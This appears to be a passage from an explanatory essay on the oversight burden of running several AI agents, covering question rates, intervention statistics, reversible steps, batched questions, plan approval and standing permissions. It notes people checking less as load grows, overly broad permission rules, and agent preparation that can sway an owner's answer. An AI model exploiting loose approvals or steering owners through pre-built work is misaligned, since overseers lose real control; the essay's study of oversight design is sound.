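Running several agents multiplies the time their owner spends answering questions. If an agent asks one question for every ten minutes of work, and each question takes the owner two minutes to answer, one agent takes up 12 minutes of every hour and five agents take up the whole hour. Adding more agents then gets no more work done, because the owner has no time to answer more questions. Ten agents would spend half their time waiting for answers.

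In general, if there are *N* agents, each asking *q* questions per hour of work, and each question takes *m* minutes, the owner can keep up only if

*N* × *q* × *m* ≤ 60.

To spend the same amount of time answering questions, an owner who doubles the number of agents has to halve either the number of questions each agent asks or the time each question takes. If each agent asked one question per hour of work and each question took two minutes, the owner could keep 30 agents going but would do nothing else all day.

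Better agents may need to ask less at each step. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The total number of interventions still rises if the number of sessions grows faster than interventions per session fall.

People may also cope with the load by checking less. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of the individual actions Claude took on the simplest tasks in other companies' software, and in 67 percent on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people are less involved in longer and harder jobs, where an early misunderstanding can affect more steps.

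### Alternatives to asking

An agent can often avoid a question by taking a step that the owner can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, so agents should rarely have to stop just because a step can't be undone. But a step can become harder to undo over time. If the file agent rearranges the folders, it can reverse every step that same day. Once colleagues have spent a week saving new work in them, restoring the old arrangement becomes a substantial task.

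The agent can also state its assumptions. A note such as "I took 'old' to mean untouched for two years" takes seconds to read. This works well for a draft report, which nobody has to use until they have read the note, but not for an email the agent has already sent. The list of assumptions must also be short. The tool that Fang and colleagues built found six or seven unrequested choices per coding task, so a person with twenty tasks running would have well over a hundred to read.

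Batching questions reduces interruptions. If a user needs one minute to answer each question and five minutes to get back to work after each interruption, five questions take 30 minutes when asked separately and 10 when asked together. But the agent has to foresee the questions. When Li and colleagues had their agent keep a list, it changed the list partway through more than a third of the requests in the two harder sets, usually by adding a question. Some questions, such as what to call the archive, matter only after a particular answer to an earlier one. The agent also shouldn't combine several requests into one question. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, GPT-5 nano once asked a user for the exact commands, the build file, the sequence of file conversions and any custom scripts in a single numbered question.

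Approving a plan once can replace dozens of smaller approvals, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people look at plans. A useful plan must include anything the owner might object to. For the file job, that means the rule for deciding which files are old, the number of files and any that look unusual. The agent must also check back if it finds something the plan didn't cover, because approval to delete old drafts isn't approval to delete a contract stored among them.

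While an agent waits for an answer, it can do the parts of the job that every reading requires, as a robot can make a pie crust before it knows the filling. It can also prepare for the likeliest reading. If an agent organizing files is 70 percent sure that the owner wants an archive, half an hour spent preparing one has a 70 percent chance of being useful. This is safe only if the agent leaves the original files alone and discards the work if the guess is wrong. The preparation may also influence the answer, since an owner may accept an archive because it is almost finished.

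Remembering earlier answers helps most when the same question recurs, but the new case has to resemble the old one in the ways that mattered to the person. People often make their standing permissions too broad. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything, and auto mode now ignores such rules.

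A file agent could make the same mistake by remembering "delete drafts" but not that the owner said it about a finished project. It should store the circumstances along with the answer, and let the owner see and change both. According to Mowshowitz, the new *Model Spec* similarly tells the model to use what it knows of a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the current request.
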